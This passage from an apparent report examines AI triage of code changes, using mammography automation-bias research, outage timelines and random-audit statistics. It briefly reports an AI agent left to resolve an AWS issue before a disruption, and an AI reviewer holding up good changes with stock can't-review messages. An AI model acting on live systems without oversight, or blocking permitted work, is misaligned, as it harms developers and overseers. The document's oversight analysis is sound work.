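Readers have some reason to treat a missing mark as a sign that a case is normal. In the first group's earlier trial, the software left one or two of about 20 cancers in each set unmarked, compared with six to 11 of about 40 normal cases, so an unmarked case had roughly a third of the usual odds of cancer. The marks had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity in that trial. The problem arose when the software became much less reliable and its users didn't notice. Of the ten readers in the first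 group who answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found it more useful because there seemed to be fewer distracting marks. Code reviewers might also welcome a tool that began to flag less, even if it did so because it was missing more faults.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of reduced searching. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tested 47 people with no medical training, who had to find a letter T among Ls in a noisy picture (Diagnostic Imaging, *CAD May Result in Incomplete Image Observation*, 2012). Those shown marks looked at less of the picture. According to Ridley (2012), in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, they found more of the marked targets but missed more of the unmarked ones, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled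 out. In a second experiment, where the marks helped people identify a target more than locate it, there was no clear gain or loss.

The Ts were simple targets and the searchers were mostly young volunteers, so the effect may not be the same size for experts. But radiologists seem to behave similarly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

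### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can make people overlook what the machine left out, as in the studies above, and it can also make them accept the machine's false suggestions. More careful searching would help with the first mistake but would do little for the second, because the reader is already looking at the right place and draws the wrong conclusion.

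In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
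|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the software's suggestion was wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because some of those mammograms may have been hard to rate without any suggestion. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since neighbouring points on the scale can lead to the same treatment.

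Experience protected readers better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI's marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. An aneurysm has a definite shape that an expert can check, whereas the mammogram ratings required finer judgement. Code reviewers might likewise reject a false warning about a missing file more easily than a false claim that a function is too risky.

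### When harm is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in a working hospital in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal queue, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed only 12%. They knew the session was a test, which may also have made them more careful.

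At the hypothetical organisation, triage raises the share of harmful changes in the human reviewers' queue from 1% to 2.2%, which should improve their catch rate, though probably only slightly. In the hospital study, the share of cancers rose about a hundredfold, from around half a percent to 50%, and the catch rate rose by 18 percentage points. If each doubling of the share raised the catch rate equally, triage would add about three points, short of the 5.5 that the organisation needs to break even. This estimate is crude, since nobody has measured the effect in code review, but it suggests that reviewers would also have to use the time they save to read more carefully.

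Some of the improvement may come from reviewers objecting more readily. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI triage gives radiologists a list of mammograms that are more likely to show cancer, they may shift their threshold without realising it. They would then catch more cancers but also call back more healthy women.

### The Swedish trial

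Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial in England, found that one reader with marking software could do about as well. Of 227 cancers, two readers found 199 and one reader with the software found 198. The best evidence on using AI to allocate human readers comes from MASAI, a later, large randomised trial in Sweden, which kept the second reader for the images that seemed riskiest.

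The study's AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious places. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

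| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That implies a little over one reading per mammogram instead of two, so only about a tenth of the mammograms can have had a second reader.

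The interval cancers matter most for safety, because a programme can find more cancers at screening by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have done harm. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%.

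These results are much better than those from the older marking software. One likely reason is that modern AI is more accurate, but the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sending the riskiest images to two people. It does show that an organisation can cut a large share of human readings without losing sensitivity, at least when AI chooses which readings to cut and helps with the rest.

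However, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial resembles the Claude Code team's rule of two approvals for high-risk changes and one for medium-risk changes, but it had no equivalent of the low-risk changes that need no approval. Removing the second reader is also safer than removing the only one, because the remaining reader can still catch what the AI missed.

The study of different AI versions, which used past mammograms from Norway, gives a rough idea of what would happen if nobody read the lower-scoring images. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so a programme that read only top-scoring images would have left the other 12.9% unread. That is close to the hypothetical organisation's 12 false lows out of 100. A newer version would have left 6.5% unread. But both versions gave the top score to only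 about 45% of interval cancers. The update improved the AI mostly on cancers that people were already finding, and a better AI code reviewer could likewise improve mostly on bugs that people already find.

### How far this applies to code

Unlike a mammogram, code has an author, so a reviewer can ask the developer what she meant. The developer can also fix flagged faults before the review, so unflagged faults make up a larger share of those left for the reviewer to find. Flags could therefore mislead code reviewers more than they mislead radiologists, even if the software is equally good. Reviewers who trust the developer also have another reason to check less carefully.

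Code reviewers can check a flag by running the program. If the software flags that small orders might ship free, a reviewer can enter a €20 order and see whether shipping is charged. A false flag wastes a few minutes, while a false mark on a mammogram can lead to a biopsy. Accepting a wrong suggestion should therefore be less of a problem in code, provided reviewers check. Running the program helps much less with faults the software didn't flag, because people usually test only what they already suspect.

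Faults in code are also more varied. Radiologists reading mammograms look mainly for masses and small deposits of calcium, which appear at particular places on the image. A fault in code may be a missing permission check, with no line to mark, or a conflict between two hunks that are each correct alone. To find it, a reviewer has to work out what the program does, which is different from spotting a T among Ls. The percentages from mammography probably don't hold for code, but the reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study also kept to the places the AI had marked.

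The biggest practical difference between mammography and code review is how easily misses can be counted afterwards. Lehman and colleagues could use registries to count cancers diagnosed within a year of each mammogram, and they still needed hundreds of thousands of images to show that the software wasn't helping. A software company has fewer harmful changes and a less complete record of them, so it probably couldn't tell from its incident numbers if flags were making its reviewers worse. It would need a trial with seeded defects.

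### Reading first and seeing the marks afterwards

One remedy is to have people search before they see any marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared ways of showing marks to people searching mammograms in which cancers were rare. Participants who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. When participants could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them in only about a third of cases, so leaving the choice to readers may waste much of what the software finds.

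Telling radiologists to examine each film before looking at the software's marks isn't enough. The FDA has required them to work in that order, yet the marks brought no benefit in the American clinics. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study had similar instructions, but the printout with the marks was beside them from the start. A code review tool can enforce the order that Tufano and colleagues suggest by hiding its flags until the reviewer has commented. Reviewers in a hurry could still submit an empty first review to see the flags, so the organisation should check how often this happens.

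People can also defer to the AI after forming their own opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

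Another approach is to hide the AI's opinion from the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readings together worked better than the usual two. A code review system could likewise hide the AI's findings until a person approves the change, then block the merge if the AI has found a serious fault that the person didn't mention. Some changes would need an extra round of discussion, but the person's review would remain independent.

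The wording of the AI's output matters too. In *The message matters* (Kunar, 2024), the software showed a written message beside the mammogram instead of a mark on it. People still relied on the message too much when it was wrong. They missed fewer cancers when the software showed only definite warnings than when it also reported that images were clear. A code review tool could likewise show warnings without adding a green tick or "no issues found" to everything else.

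Dratsch suggests showing the probability behind each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). These ideas are sensible, but his experiment didn't test them, and plausible remedies sometimes fail. For example, people remember poorly which parts of an image they have already searched, yet *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports that showing them where they had looked made no useful difference. A code review tool that shows which files someone has opened may not help much either.

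## What happens to a harmful change that was marked low-risk

Reviewers never see the hypothetical organisation's 12 false lows a month, so flags and summaries can't help with them. Only later barriers can limit the damage. Suppose triage approves two of the shop's harmful changes, the free-delivery change and the one that removes the check on who can open an invoice.

### From approval to incident report

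The change first goes through the remaining automated tests, which stop code that crashes or breaks something a developer thought to test. Both changes pass, because the free-delivery test contains the same mistake as the code, and no test checks whether a logged-in customer can get another customer's invoice. Tests also miss faults that appear only under conditions they don't reproduce. In November 2026, a defect in a fix that Microsoft had begun to release in July brought down Outlook and other office services worldwide. According to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, load tests had missed the defect because they focused on weaker hardware, while it was worse on newer machines with more processing cores.

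Some systems, including RADAR, then wait before landing the change so that a person can object. This catches a fault only if someone who would recognise it happens to look. A colleague who maintains the shop's prices might open a change called "Free delivery over €50", but few people would open one called "Simplify invoice page". With 200 automatic approvals a day, the delay probably helps little unless the software notifies someone with a reason to care, such as the owner of the file. Fast release also leaves little time to object after the change lands. At Intercom, merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average.

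Releasing a change to a small share of users first catches faults that are frequent and visible, such as the sudden loss of delivery fees. Rarer faults can go unnoticed. If a fault breaks one order in 1,000 and the first customers place 500 orders, there is a 61% chance that none of those orders breaks. The invoice change also goes unnoticed, because it breaks nothing for honest customers.

A staged release also tests a change only under the conditions present during the rollout. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says bug undetected in data centres since July triggered worldwide outage* reports that Microsoft released its July fix gradually over several weeks, and that the fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The servers failed when traffic rose while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason.

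The release system can fail too. Microsoft normally sends updates to its login service through five groups over several days. In 2020, a bug sent one update to all five at once, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. The same bug had corrupted the data that automatic rollback needed, so engineers had to undo the update by hand.

Once users are affected, engineers have to notice the problem, find the change responsible and revert it. Microsoft's published times show that noticing can be the quickest step. During a network failure in January 2023, monitoring detected trouble seven minutes after planned maintenance began, and engineers found the faulty command 68 minutes later. The last services recovered more than five and a half hours after the start, according to ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage?* w.media's *Microsoft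 Azure outage* reports that in July 2026 a rollback restored another Microsoft network in 41 minutes, and all affected services were working 75 minutes later.

The November 2026 failure took much longer. Engineers took three hours to work out that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic. They reversed the faulty change on the first servers about 15 hours after the outage began, according to the times in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. None of these three failures is known to involve automatic approval. Ordinary reverts are probably faster, because these failures were serious enough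 to make the news.

Releasing changes slowly gives engineers more time to notice a fault, but it can delay the repair. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* cites a Reuters report that an earlier fix took five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's systems. The company now wants to deploy urgent security fixes worldwide within an hour of detecting a problem. Fixes released that quickly will get less testing on real traffic.

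An incident report comes too late for the first victims, but it can prevent a repeat if it shows how the change was approved. According to North, when an incident report at Rewind refers to a change, the software automatically shows whether AI approved it and retrieves the original verdict. The invoice change will lead to an incident report only if somebody discovers the hole.

### Harm that remains after a revert

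A revert restores the old code, but it doesn't restore data or take back what the program has already sent out. The total loss is therefore

loss per hour × hours until the revert + loss that remains afterwards

Faster recovery reduces only the first part.

| Fault | What the revert stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout crashes | The crash | Lost sales |
| Small orders ship free | Further free orders | Missed delivery fees |
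| Customers pay twice | Further double charges | Refunds, which the shop can work out from its records |
| The program stores the wrong tax | Further wrong records | Old wrong records, perhaps in the backups too |
| Customers can open each other's invoices | Further access | Any copies they have made |
| An attacker exploits a security hole | Use of that hole | Stolen data, and any other way in that the attacker created |
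| A new rule deletes old backups | Further deletions | The missing backups |

The last row is a particular concern at Rewind, a backup company. North says a change to Rewind's retention policy, which sets how long the company keeps data, can't be undone the way a change to a feature can.

Engineers can sometimes prepare systems so that harm can be undone. El Cronista reports that during the November outage, Microsoft extended the period for retrying email delivery from 24 to 48 hours and found no business messages permanently lost. The shop could likewise hide deleted records for a month before erasing them, but no similar measure works for leaked data.

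Some areas therefore should not depend on recovery after release. Login, permissions, passwords and encryption are already on Rewind's protected list, and an organisation should add:

- personal data, including what the program logs or sends to other companies
- deletion, retention and bulk edits to stored records
- payments that the organisation can't easily recall
- the release and rollback software itself

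Critics of triage could object that a false low skips the strongest check in any area. Tests and monitoring detect symptoms, whereas a reviewer can ask why the invoice page no longer checks who is viewing it. Defenders can reply that reviewers miss a lot too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which in some cases found up to 80% of errors before testing. Those inspections used trained moderators, written checklists and face-to-face meetings, but most modern review is much lighter. At the 45% catch rate used earlier, reviewers would have stopped only about five of the 12 false lows.

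The objection matters most where the harm is permanent. Suppose a quick revert limits the loss from 10 of the 12 false lows to $6,000 each, while the other two cause lasting harm worth $270,000 each. The average loss is still $50,000. Having people review all 6,000 low-risk changes would cost $360,000 and prevent about $270,000 of losses. If both expensive faults are among 600 changes in the areas listed above, reviewing only those 600 would cost $36,000 and prevent about $243,000 of losses.

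### Responding to a miss

Suppose a customer reports that she can see a stranger's invoice. Engineers revert the change and check the access records to find out whose invoices other people opened. The organisation then has to repair its triage:

1. **Stop automatic approval for the source or area.** If a coding agent wrote the change, people review everything else produced under the same instructions. They also review every change to permissions code, whoever wrote it.
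2. **Search for similar approved changes.** The agent may have removed the invoice check because it looked unused, and done the same on the order page. People read earlier automatic approvals that came from the same agent, touched related files or got a similar explanation from the AI reviewer.
3. **Find out what failed.** If the file should have been on the protected list, the rules failed. If the AI reviewer described the removal as tidying up, its instructions or the context it received may be at fault. If the score was low because the file had a clean record, a new rule will help sooner than retraining.
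4. **Correct it and test the correction.** The new version should catch this change and others like it without sending thousands of harmless ones to people. Engineers can check this on past changes.
5. **Restore automatic approval gradually.** A silent phase like Vercel's can show whether the correction works on new changes.

Corrections to the AI reviewer also need human review. At Rewind, the reviewer can't edit its own instructions or policy, and a person must approve every change to them. When engineers suppress a type of warning because it seems unhelpful, the suppression expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. This prevents a week of complaints from permanently hiding a real type of fault.

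One miss can be strong evidence of a particular gap, such as a file missing from the protected list, but it is weak evidence of how often triage misses harmful changes. Suppose a good system causes an average of one incident every two months and a bad one causes two a month. The chance of exactly one incident in a given month is about 30% for the good system and 27% for the bad one, so one incident hardly distinguishes them. Estimating the miss rate requires a random sample of low-risk changes.

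Rewind's target for the 90 days after full rollout is no incidents or reverts from changes that only AI approved. A target of zero ensures that people investigate every miss. But whether the system meets it depends heavily on how many changes the AI approves, not only on how good the system is, because even a very safe system will eventually approve a harmful change if it approves enough of them.

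### The cost of sending too much to people

Lowering the threshold for all changes after a miss loses money, because reviewing an average low-risk change costs more than it saves, as the threshold calculation showed. If the hypothetical organisation sends another 1,000 of these changes to people each month, it loses about $15,000.

The extra reviews also delay everyone else. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submitting a change to finishing its review is proportional to 1 / (capacity − arrivals). If the organisation can review 5,500 changes a month, raising arrivals from 4,000 to 5,000 cuts spare capacity from 1,500 to 500 and triples that time. Real review queues are more complicated, but their delays also grow quickly near capacity. An urgent repair may then wait behind hundreds of harmless changes.

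Reviewers also learn from false highs that the changes they receive are usually fine. With the extra 1,000 changes, one in 56 would be harmful instead of one in 45. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may start to treat the high-risk label as a formality and catch fewer of the 88 harmful changes that triage correctly sent to people.

Rewind forbids its AI reviewer to comment on naming conventions because, North says, a reviewer that "cries wolf about style" gets ignored when it finds a real problem. The company also tried requiring a second AI product, GitHub Copilot, to check changes before automatic approval. Copilot held up good changes by posting standard messages that it could not review them, so Rewind made Copilot's comments advisory.

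An organisation can find rules that mark too many safe changes as high-risk by recording which rule sent each change to a person and whether the reviewer found a problem. A rule that sends 500 styling changes to people without revealing a fault probably needs narrowing. The same record would be a poor reason to drop a rule about customer data, because a single fault there could do enough harm to justify all the reviews.

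### Documented incidents and restored sign-offs

No company or major news organisation appears to have publicly and clearly traced a specific outage in 2025 or 2026 to a change that AI had approved without a person. Meta's figures imply that changes RADAR reviewed have caused a few incidents, but Adams and colleagues don't describe one from approval to repair, and they list the rate at which defects escape as future work. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence of safety, because companies rarely publish who or what approved a faulty change.

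Amazon comes closest to a confirmed case of restoring human sign-off after a disruption. In December 2025, a fault affected Cost Explorer, a service of its cloud division, AWS. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. GeekWire reports that Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual action. The company still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. The safeguard also concerns access to live systems rather than approval of code changes.

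A second case at Amazon is disputed. In March 2026, its retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

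Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. It says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Even if the newspaper's account is right, it describes changes made with AI help, which people may well have reviewed.

The outages of November 2026 don't provide a case either. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its outage. Roda reports in *When nobody checks the work* that a router replacement led the US aviation regulator to halt departures nationwide the next day, and that nobody has linked this to AI.

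AI did contribute indirectly to other failures that month. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked outages at several banks and the National Security Agency to badly implemented security patches. AI models had been finding software vulnerabilities faster than staff could safely fix them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to fully test every update, because attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities in the meantime. It isn't clear who approved the patches at the banks, but requiring a person to approve them would not have given those teams more time to test.

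## Auditing a random sample of the changes no one reviewed

The hypothetical organisation lands 12 harmful changes a month without anyone reading them, but nobody there knows that number. To estimate it, people have to read an audit sample, which software picks at random from the 6,000 low-risk changes.

### Why incidents give too low a count

The incident record leaves out many false lows. Suppose a month's false lows contain 12 faults. Within three months 8 of them surface, 5 of those lead to a recorded incident, and engineers trace 4 to the right change. After three months, then, the record shows only 4 of the 12. An auditor could notice the missing invoice check on the day the change lands, before any customer has opened someone else's invoice.

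Auditing a random sample lets engineers estimate how many unreviewed changes are harmful, because each change has a known chance of selection whether or not it looks suspicious. Auditing the most suspicious changes usually finds more faults per hour, but it can't show how many there are in total. Suppose engineers read the 300 most suspicious changes and find 3 harmful ones. Applying that 1% rate to all 6,000 changes gives 60 harmful changes, five times the true number. Counting only the 3 makes triage look four times safer than it is. Both estimates leave out faults that nobody suspected, like the one in the change called "Simplify invoice page".

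### Drawing and reading the sample

An audit could run as follows:

1. Define the population, for example every change that landed in October without a person reading it first. This includes the output of programs the organisation trusts, because the estimate can't cover a group with no chance of selection. Low-risk changes whose authors asked for a review belong in a separate count.
2. Draw the sample after triage has classified the changes. A developer who knew in advance that an auditor would read her change might take more care with it, and the audited changes would then be safer than the rest.
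3. Put the sampled changes in the ordinary review queue without marking them as audits. Hide the risk score and the AI reviewer's verdict.
4. Have the auditor choose from a fixed set of verdicts, such as "harmless", "minor fault", "harmful" and "can't tell". A second person checks every "harmful" and tries to settle every "can't tell".
5. Estimate the number of harmful changes in the whole population, with an upper bound.
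6. Repair what the auditors found, and compare the result with a rule that the organisation set beforehand.

The third step matters because people who know that software has already cleared something may check it less carefully. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in searching legal documents, lists this bias among the reasons checks on discarded documents can mislead. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes one way to avoid it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that an automatic grader had passed, along with a random half of the reference solutions. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as usual, and METR didn't tell them where each change came from. Hiding an audit is harder in triage, because a reviewer who normally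 sees only risky changes may guess that a corrected code comment is part of one.

The second opinion in step 4 matters because harmful changes are rare. If auditors wrongly flag 1 in 200 harmless changes, 300 audits a month will produce about 1.5 false alarms. The sample will contain only 0.6 harmful changes on average, so most flagged changes would be harmless. Running the code can often show whether a flagged change is harmful.

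### What a clean audit proves

Most small audits will find nothing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, warns them not to assume that a technique is safe because no patient has been harmed so far. It recommends a rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients was harmed, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is at most about 3/n.

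The rule follows from the chance of finding nothing. If a share p of the unread changes is harmful, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p.

If all 300 audited changes are clean, the upper bound is 1%, or about 60 harmful changes among 6,000. The true number is 12, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 55% of the time. If triage let through twice as many, the sample would still miss all 24 about 30% of the time.

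Finding one harmful change raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n. The table gives the bound as a percentage, with the equivalent number of harmful changes per 6,000 in brackets.

| Changes audited | None harmful | One harmful | Two harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% (180) | 4.7% (285) | 6.3% (378) |
| 300 | 1.0% (60) | 1.6% (95) | 2.1% (126) |
| 600 | 0.50% (30) | 0.79% (47) | 1.05% (63) |
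| 1,500 | 0.20% (12) | 0.32% (19) | 0.42% (25) |
| 3,000 | 0.10% (6) | 0.16% (9) | 0.21% (13) |

At $60 each, 300 audits a month cost $18,000, which is 5% of what the organisation saves by skipping 6,000 reviews. A year's 3,600 audits are enough for a useful estimate if triage doesn't change much over that time. Proving that the average risk is below the 0.27% review threshold would take about 1,100 audits with no harmful change. At the true rate of 0.2%, the chance of finding no harmful change in that many audits is only about one in ten.

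The upper bound is also a poor basis for decisions. If the organisation used 1% in its threshold calculation after 300 clean audits, reviewing a low-risk change would seem to save $225 on average, and people would go back to reading all 6,000. The real saving is $45, less than the $60 a review costs. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that this kind of caution can backfire, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They favour a Bayesian estimate, which combines the sample with what people knew beforehand.

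An organisation that claims no prior knowledge still has this problem, because there is more than one way to express ignorance. After 300 clean audits, two standard ways give estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%, which are on opposite sides of the review threshold. If the organisation treats its earlier evidence as equivalent to 500 audits with one harmful change, 300 more clean audits bring the estimate to 1 in 800, or about 0.13%. People can disagree about whether the earlier evidence deserves that much weight, but the assumption is explicit.

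### Correcting for what auditors miss

So far the calculations have treated auditors as perfect. If they catch only a share s of the harmful changes they read, the estimate becomes

harmful changes in the population ≈ population × harmful changes found / (changes audited × s)

If auditors find two harmful changes in 1,000 audits, the estimate for 6,000 unreviewed changes is 12 if auditors catch every harmful change they audit, and 24 if they catch half. Catching only half also doubles the upper bound, so it would be about 120 harmful changes after 300 audits that found none. If there were actually 12, auditors who catch half would report no harmful changes in about 74% of months.

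The organisation can estimate s, the auditors' catch rate, by seeding defects, but the result is imprecise. If auditors catch 20 of 40 seeded faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, so the audit's defect estimate might need multiplying by anything from about 1.5 to nearly 3. The seeded faults should also resemble those that triage misses, because auditors who catch most planted logic errors may still overlook a missing permission check.

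Auditors would catch more faults with extra time and instructions to run the code. But they would then know that the change was being audited, which may undo part of the benefit. An organisation could run audits with and without the extra time and instructions for a while and compare their catch rates on seeded faults.

### Auditing riskier changes more heavily

The 6,000 low-risk changes aren't equally safe, and auditors will find more harmful ones if they concentrate on those nearest the cut-off. They can do this with stratified sampling, which divides the changes into groups, called strata, and samples each group at its own rate. The estimate stays correct on average if auditors count each harmful change they find as 1 divided by its chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A harmful change with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as 10 if it is selected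 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1 over many audits.

Suppose 1,000 of each month's low-risk changes are close to the cut-off and include 8 harmful ones, while the other 5,000 include 4. The organisation audits 100 from the first group and 200 from the second every month. A typical year, with perfect auditors, would look like this:

| | Near the cut-off | Other low-risk changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
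| Changes in the year | 12,000 | 60,000 | 72,000 |
| Harmful (unknown to the organisation) | 96 | 48 | 144 |
| Audited | 1,200 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| Harmful changes found | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 25 | |
| Estimate | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The estimate of 150 is close to the true 144. Without the weights, finding 12 harmful changes in 3,600 audits would give an estimate of 240 for the year. A simple random sample of the same size would find only about 7 harmful changes, and its typical error would be about 15% larger.

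If the organisation shifted the audit further towards changes near the cut-off, checking 200 of them each month and only 100 of the others, auditors would find about 20 harmful changes a year. But the estimate would be no more precise overall than one from simple random sampling. Each harmful change found in the safer group would count as 50, so finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate a lot. An organisation that mainly wants to find faults to repair might still prefer this design.

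A report that estimates zero harmful changes in a group should also give the upper bound. If 200 audits in one month find no harmful changes, the 5,000 safer changes could still include about 75 harmful ones.

### Elusion tests and random tax audits

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which may hold millions of emails. Lawyers use keywords or ranking software to find the documents likely to be relevant, and nobody reads most of the rest. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the discarded documents, and the elusion rate is the share that is relevant. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a case in which the court found the test a reasonable and proportionate way to check agreed keywords. If the sample contained relevant documents, the other side would receive them and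 could ask for more.

The test has the same weakness as an audit of code, because relevant documents can be very rare. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* notes that random sampling becomes more burdensome as their share falls. Philip Favro, the special master (a court-appointed official) in a 2023 patent dispute, shows in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* how a tiny rate can mislead. Deal Genius had discarded 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. That rate implies about 493 missed documents (the upper bound is about 1,550), nine times the 54 it had just handed over. Its opponent asked for one more keyword search of the discarded documents, which returned 28, all of them relevant. Favro then ordered a review of another 50.

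Favro gives an elusion rate of 2% as an example of a benchmark below which the two sides might agree to stop searching. He adds that they may want to continue anyway if relevant documents are rare and the pile is large. For code, a 2% benchmark would be useless. Only 1% of the hypothetical organisation's changes are harmful, so it could approve changes at random and easily meet the benchmark.

Discarded documents aren't the only place to look for mistakes, because people also misjudge the documents they read. ACEDS gives an invented example:

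| | People judged relevant | People judged irrelevant | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The search found an estimated 76% of the relevant documents when only the unread documents were sampled, but 37% when all three groups were sampled and weighted by size. ACEDS also cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a sample of the discarded documents indicated that the software had found 100% of the relevant ones. A blinded expert review of a sample from the whole collection gave 64%, because human reviewers had rejected relevant documents. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but judges in two large American cases have also insisted on sampling all three groups.

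The same applies to code review. If reviewers at the hypothetical organisation catch 45% of the harmful changes they see, they approve about 48 harmful ones a month, four times as many as are merged unread. An audit of unread changes alone would miss four fifths of the harmful changes that get through. The organisation should therefore also audit some of the changes that people approved. A sample of 300 of these would include about four harmful ones, so a problem there would show up much sooner.

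Tax authorities use random audits for much the same purpose. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits because something about them looks wrong. This is a sensible way to recover money, but the results would make taxpayers as a whole seem less honest than they are. The IRS therefore also audits a random sample through its National Research Program to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It stratifies and weights the sample, and raises its estimates to allow for income that its examiners fail to detect. The results also help it improve the formula it uses to pick suspicious returns, much as a software organisation can use audits to retrain its risk score.

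### What companies report

None of the published accounts from Meta, Vercel, Rewind, Intercom, Ona and Customer.io describes a random audit of AI-approved changes. Some of these companies may run one without mentioning it, but there is no published audit rate or result to compare with their revert and incident figures.

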